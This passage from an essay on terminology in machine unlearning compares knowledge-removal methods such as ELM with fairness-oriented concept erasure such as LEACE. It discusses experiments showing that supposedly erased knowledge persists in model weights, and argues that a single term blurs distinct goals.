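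Their more modest working objective is that the model should write coherent text that it would not itself classify as showing knowledge of the subject. They test for four properties: "innocence" (poor answers to exam questions and no knowledge that probes can detect in the internal layers), "specificity" (intact abilities elsewhere), "seamlessness" (fluent writing) and robustness to adversarial prompts. With ELM, the score of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the WMDP biology questions fell from 82.4% to 33.7%.

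These tests rightly measure knowledge. ELM trains the model to write differently about hazardous subjects than about others, so it is clearly not an attempt at invariance to the topic. The opening phrase implies more than the objective requires, but that gap is between removal and suppression. The shared name may still lead someone who knows LEACE's theorem to expect a similar guarantee, which ELM doesn't have and Gandikota and colleagues don't claim.

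ELM takes its idea from earlier work on image generators, which uses the same vocabulary. In that work, Gandikota and other colleagues trained a generator to imitate a copy of itself that they had guided away from certain content. According to Triantafillou and colleagues, researchers typically judge such methods by the images the model produces. Those images are better evidence that the model no longer draws in van Gogh's style than that its weights no longer contain the style.

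Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi (2025) argue in *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?* that an artist who asks for the removal of a style may expect the stronger claim to hold, with the style removed completely and irreversibly. They quote the developers of one erasure method, who admit that highly adversarial prompts "may still trigger partial leakage". Specialists can find that caveat in the paper, but an artist who learns only that a company has "erased" her style has no reason to look for it.

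### Both goals under one heading

Related-work sections often list the two goals together. An appendix to *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) defines concept erasure as "removing attributes from a model's representations or behavior". Its examples from language research are training a model until a classifier can't detect an attribute and removing specific pieces of knowledge. The next paragraph of the appendix covers methods that stop image generators from drawing a concept.

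Their experiments concern only knowledge. They trained small two-layer networks on logical formulas. A typical network receives 16 on-off inputs, divided into four groups, and has to answer "yes" if every input in at least one group is on. Each group is a *clause*, which stands for a concept. The networks are small enough that researchers can see directly in the weights how they encode each clause.

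The researchers made networks stop recognising one clause while still recognising the others. They used gradient ascent, distillation into a new network, and a *task vector*. For the task vector, they trained a copy to recognise the clause better, then subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original weights. They then fine-tuned the networks for up to 60 epochs (passes through the data) and recorded how many epochs each one took to recognise the erased clause 80% of the time again. The table gives the medians.

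| Unlearning method | Fine-tuned on the erased clause | Fine-tuned only on other clauses | Networks that recovered from other clauses alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 37 | 46% |
| Task vector | 10 | 14 | 83% |
| Distillation into a new network | 17 | not reached | 0% |

After unlearning with gradient ascent or the task vector, the weights that encode the erased clause still pointed in almost exactly the same direction as before. During recovery, they mostly moved back along the path they had taken during unlearning. Kodama and colleagues conclude that supposedly erased knowledge persists in the weights, and their measurements support this for their small networks. The mixed heading in the appendix doesn't affect this result, because they test no method for hiding attributes.

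Applying the conclusion to everything under that heading would be a mistake. A company that erases gender from its CV vectors doesn't change the model's weights, so the erasure hasn't failed if the weights still hold information about gender.

The clause experiment also happens to separate the two goals. After unlearning, the network's output for an input that satisfies only the erased clause is much like its output for one that satisfies none, but the clause remains in the weights. The network is therefore roughly invariant to the clause without being ignorant of it, a distinction that is hard to express when one term covers both goals.

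Aslam and colleagues mix the two goals in a different way. They list bias mitigation as a purpose of unlearning, alongside privacy, security and copyright, and object that current benchmarks, including TOFU, may not carry over to real needs such as "removing subtle, distributed biases". Replacing TOFU's invented authors with real ones would make it more realistic, but it would still measure what a model knows about authors and could not detect bias in hiring scores. Their main argument, about whether unlearning gives people what they are entitled to, does not depend on the bias example.

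### Reserving the word for deletion

Yoon and colleagues, in their position paper on terminology, would call something machine unlearning only if its standard is retraining without a specified forget set. They sort the other uses of the word in research on language models into five groups by intent:

- making certain outputs less likely, as gradient ascent and NPO do
- scrambling internal activations so that the model becomes unreliable on a subject, as RMU does
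- overwriting a fact or association with a different one
- training the model to refuse or to say "I don't know"
- controlling the system during use, for example with filters, without changing the weights

None of the groups in this list covers invariance. The second comes closest because LEACE changes internal representations, but the company wants its model to stay reliable about every applicant. Most of the groups stop a model from giving certain answers, whereas a hiring model that ignores gender still has to produce a score each time. The omission is understandable in a paper about language models, since much of the work on invariance concerns classifiers. Yoon and colleagues also say that their groups overlap and aren't meant as a perfect partition.

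The broader division behind the list, between deletion, which the dataset defines, and control of behaviour, which a policy defines, fits invariance badly too. Invariance of a representation isn't a matter of behaviour. It does involve a policy, because somebody has to choose the attribute and decide between demographic parity and equalized odds, but once the company has chosen, the condition is exact. Nobody has to decide where dangerous chemistry begins, which is the kind of difficulty that led Yoon and colleagues to call goals of behaviour control subjective.

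Their advice on how to read a paper is more useful here than their categories. They suggest identifying the guarantee a paper claims and the baseline for judging it. Doing this for "Don't Forget Too Much" shows a claim about a model that never saw the feature, but no such model among the comparisons.

### Reserving the word for concepts

Triantafillou and colleagues propose nearly the reverse, calling deletion "untraining" and keeping "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour given a few examples of it. If some researchers followed one proposal and some the other, the term "machine unlearning" in a paper would be even harder to interpret than it is now.

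They list "biases" among the things people have tried to unlearn, but neither of their definitions describes invariance. The concept-level definition requires the set of all training examples that show the concept. For gender, that set is every CV, just as it was every face in the open-mouth example. The set could instead include only the CVs on which past recruiters made a biased decision. A model trained without those CVs might be fairer, but it would still violate demographic parity if a smaller share of the remaining women than men were qualified.

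Their short paragraph on concept erasure comes closer to including invariance than anything else in the three proposals. They write that concept erasure, like their concept-level unlearning, has to generalise beyond individual training examples, but that "the success criteria differ" because concept erasure doesn't have to match a retrained model. They add that concepts can be entangled, so researchers should specify what a method must preserve as well as what it should remove.

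This paragraph is accurate and would prevent several of the confusions above. But it still groups LEACE with the image generators and separates them by whether the test is on the representation or the output, though invariance can apply to either. It does not mention that an applicant's gender varies between inputs, while knowledge of van Gogh's style belongs to the model.

### Three senses of forgetting

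Aslam and colleagues come from ethics and the theory of knowledge, and divide forgetting into three modes:

1. The system never knew something, or has forgotten it exactly.
2. It knew something and has forgotten it imperfectly.
3. It knows something but does not act on it.

The first mode corresponds to training or retraining without the data. They argue that retraining is more feasible than the technical literature suggests. When Stability AI retrained its image generator Stable Diffusion for version 2.0, it left out much of the explicit material but kept the works of artists who had objected. Because a company can retrain a model, it may be legitimate to demand that the model forget something exactly, though it would be unreasonable to demand that a friend forget an embarrassing evening exactly, since people can't do that.

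Approximate unlearning belongs to the second mode. Their example is an invented man, Dorian, whose name a language model links to false allegations of fraud. For the third mode, they describe GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, which sometimes reproduced public code almost word for word. GitHub added a filter against exact matches without retraining the model. They consider this mode the weakest and compare it to a state that records where its citizens go and promises never to use the records. They recommend that developers state their intended mode and justify any choice weaker than the first.

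They mention debiasing briefly under the second mode but don't work through an example. The hiring company seems to fit the third mode better, since its model could recognise an applicant's gender without letting it affect the score. For the company, though, this is the goal, not a poor substitute for forgetting. Under the first mode, the model would never have seen gender, but it could still mark down graduates of a women's college. So ranking the modes from strong to weak makes sense for Dorian but not for invariance.

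*Situating and Understanding Machine Unlearning, Ethically* (Aslam, 2025) gives an alternative wording of the third sense, "acting as if one doesn't know X", which fits less well. For gender, that is fairness through unawareness, which doesn't by itself make decisions independent of gender.

### The case for one broad term

The simplest argument for keeping "unlearning" as a general term is that people already use it. Researchers could add a qualifier, as in "data unlearning" or "behaviour unlearning". Yoon and colleagues call this a reasonable compromise if each qualifier comes with a definite guarantee and a baseline. Otherwise, they point out, a paper can still give deletion as its motivation and then report success because the model no longer gives the reference answers.

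Triantafillou and colleagues are less satisfied with the existing labels. If a developer feeds one document to an unlearning algorithm, the model may not change, may lose only what it had memorised from that document, or may lose everything it knew about the subject. It is unclear whether all three count as "data unlearning", because the label could refer to the algorithm's input or to its result. "Feature unlearning" is ambiguous in the same way. Xu and colleagues define it by what the model has seen, while Gu and colleagues define it by what the model retains, and both test how the output depends on the feature.

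A second argument is that terminology doesn't matter as long as each paper states its problem precisely. Triantafillou and colleagues reply that a common language would help researchers transfer results and choose suitable metrics, though they admit that coordinating definitions across such a large and growing field would take a lot of work. Still, a precise paper can be clear without common terms, as Chen and colleagues' paper is. Common terms mainly help people who compare many papers or read only the abstracts.

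The shared name also helps researchers borrow methods from other fields. Chen and colleagues drew on data deletion to find a debiasing method, and Arzaghi and colleagues adapted a method that others had developed for safety and privacy. Separate names might have made these connections harder to notice, though researchers can borrow a method without adopting its original goal.

The most ambitious argument is that one formula covers both goals. Xu and Strohmer express feature unlearning and data deletion as limits on mutual information. The condition for ignorance has the same form, since it requires some aspect of the model to carry no information about something else. Researchers who can minimise mutual information in one case may well be able to reuse the mathematics in another.

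But the common form doesn't specify what varies or what an attacker can observe. The hiring company and the developer of the chat model differ on these choices. "No information about gender" could mean that scores don't depend on whether a person is a woman or a man, or that a model contains no knowledge of what gender is.

Triantafillou and colleagues describe another broad formulation, *distributional unlearning* (Allouah and colleagues, 2026). It takes one distribution of data to remove and one to preserve, and constructs a new distribution far from the first and close to the second. This suits toxic text or a dangerous subject. It does not obviously apply to invariance, because the company wants to keep the CVs of both women and men.

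A broad term therefore works as the name of a research area but is too vague for stating results. Xu and colleagues could have kept "feature unlearning" in their title if they had concluded only that their method narrows the gaps between groups.
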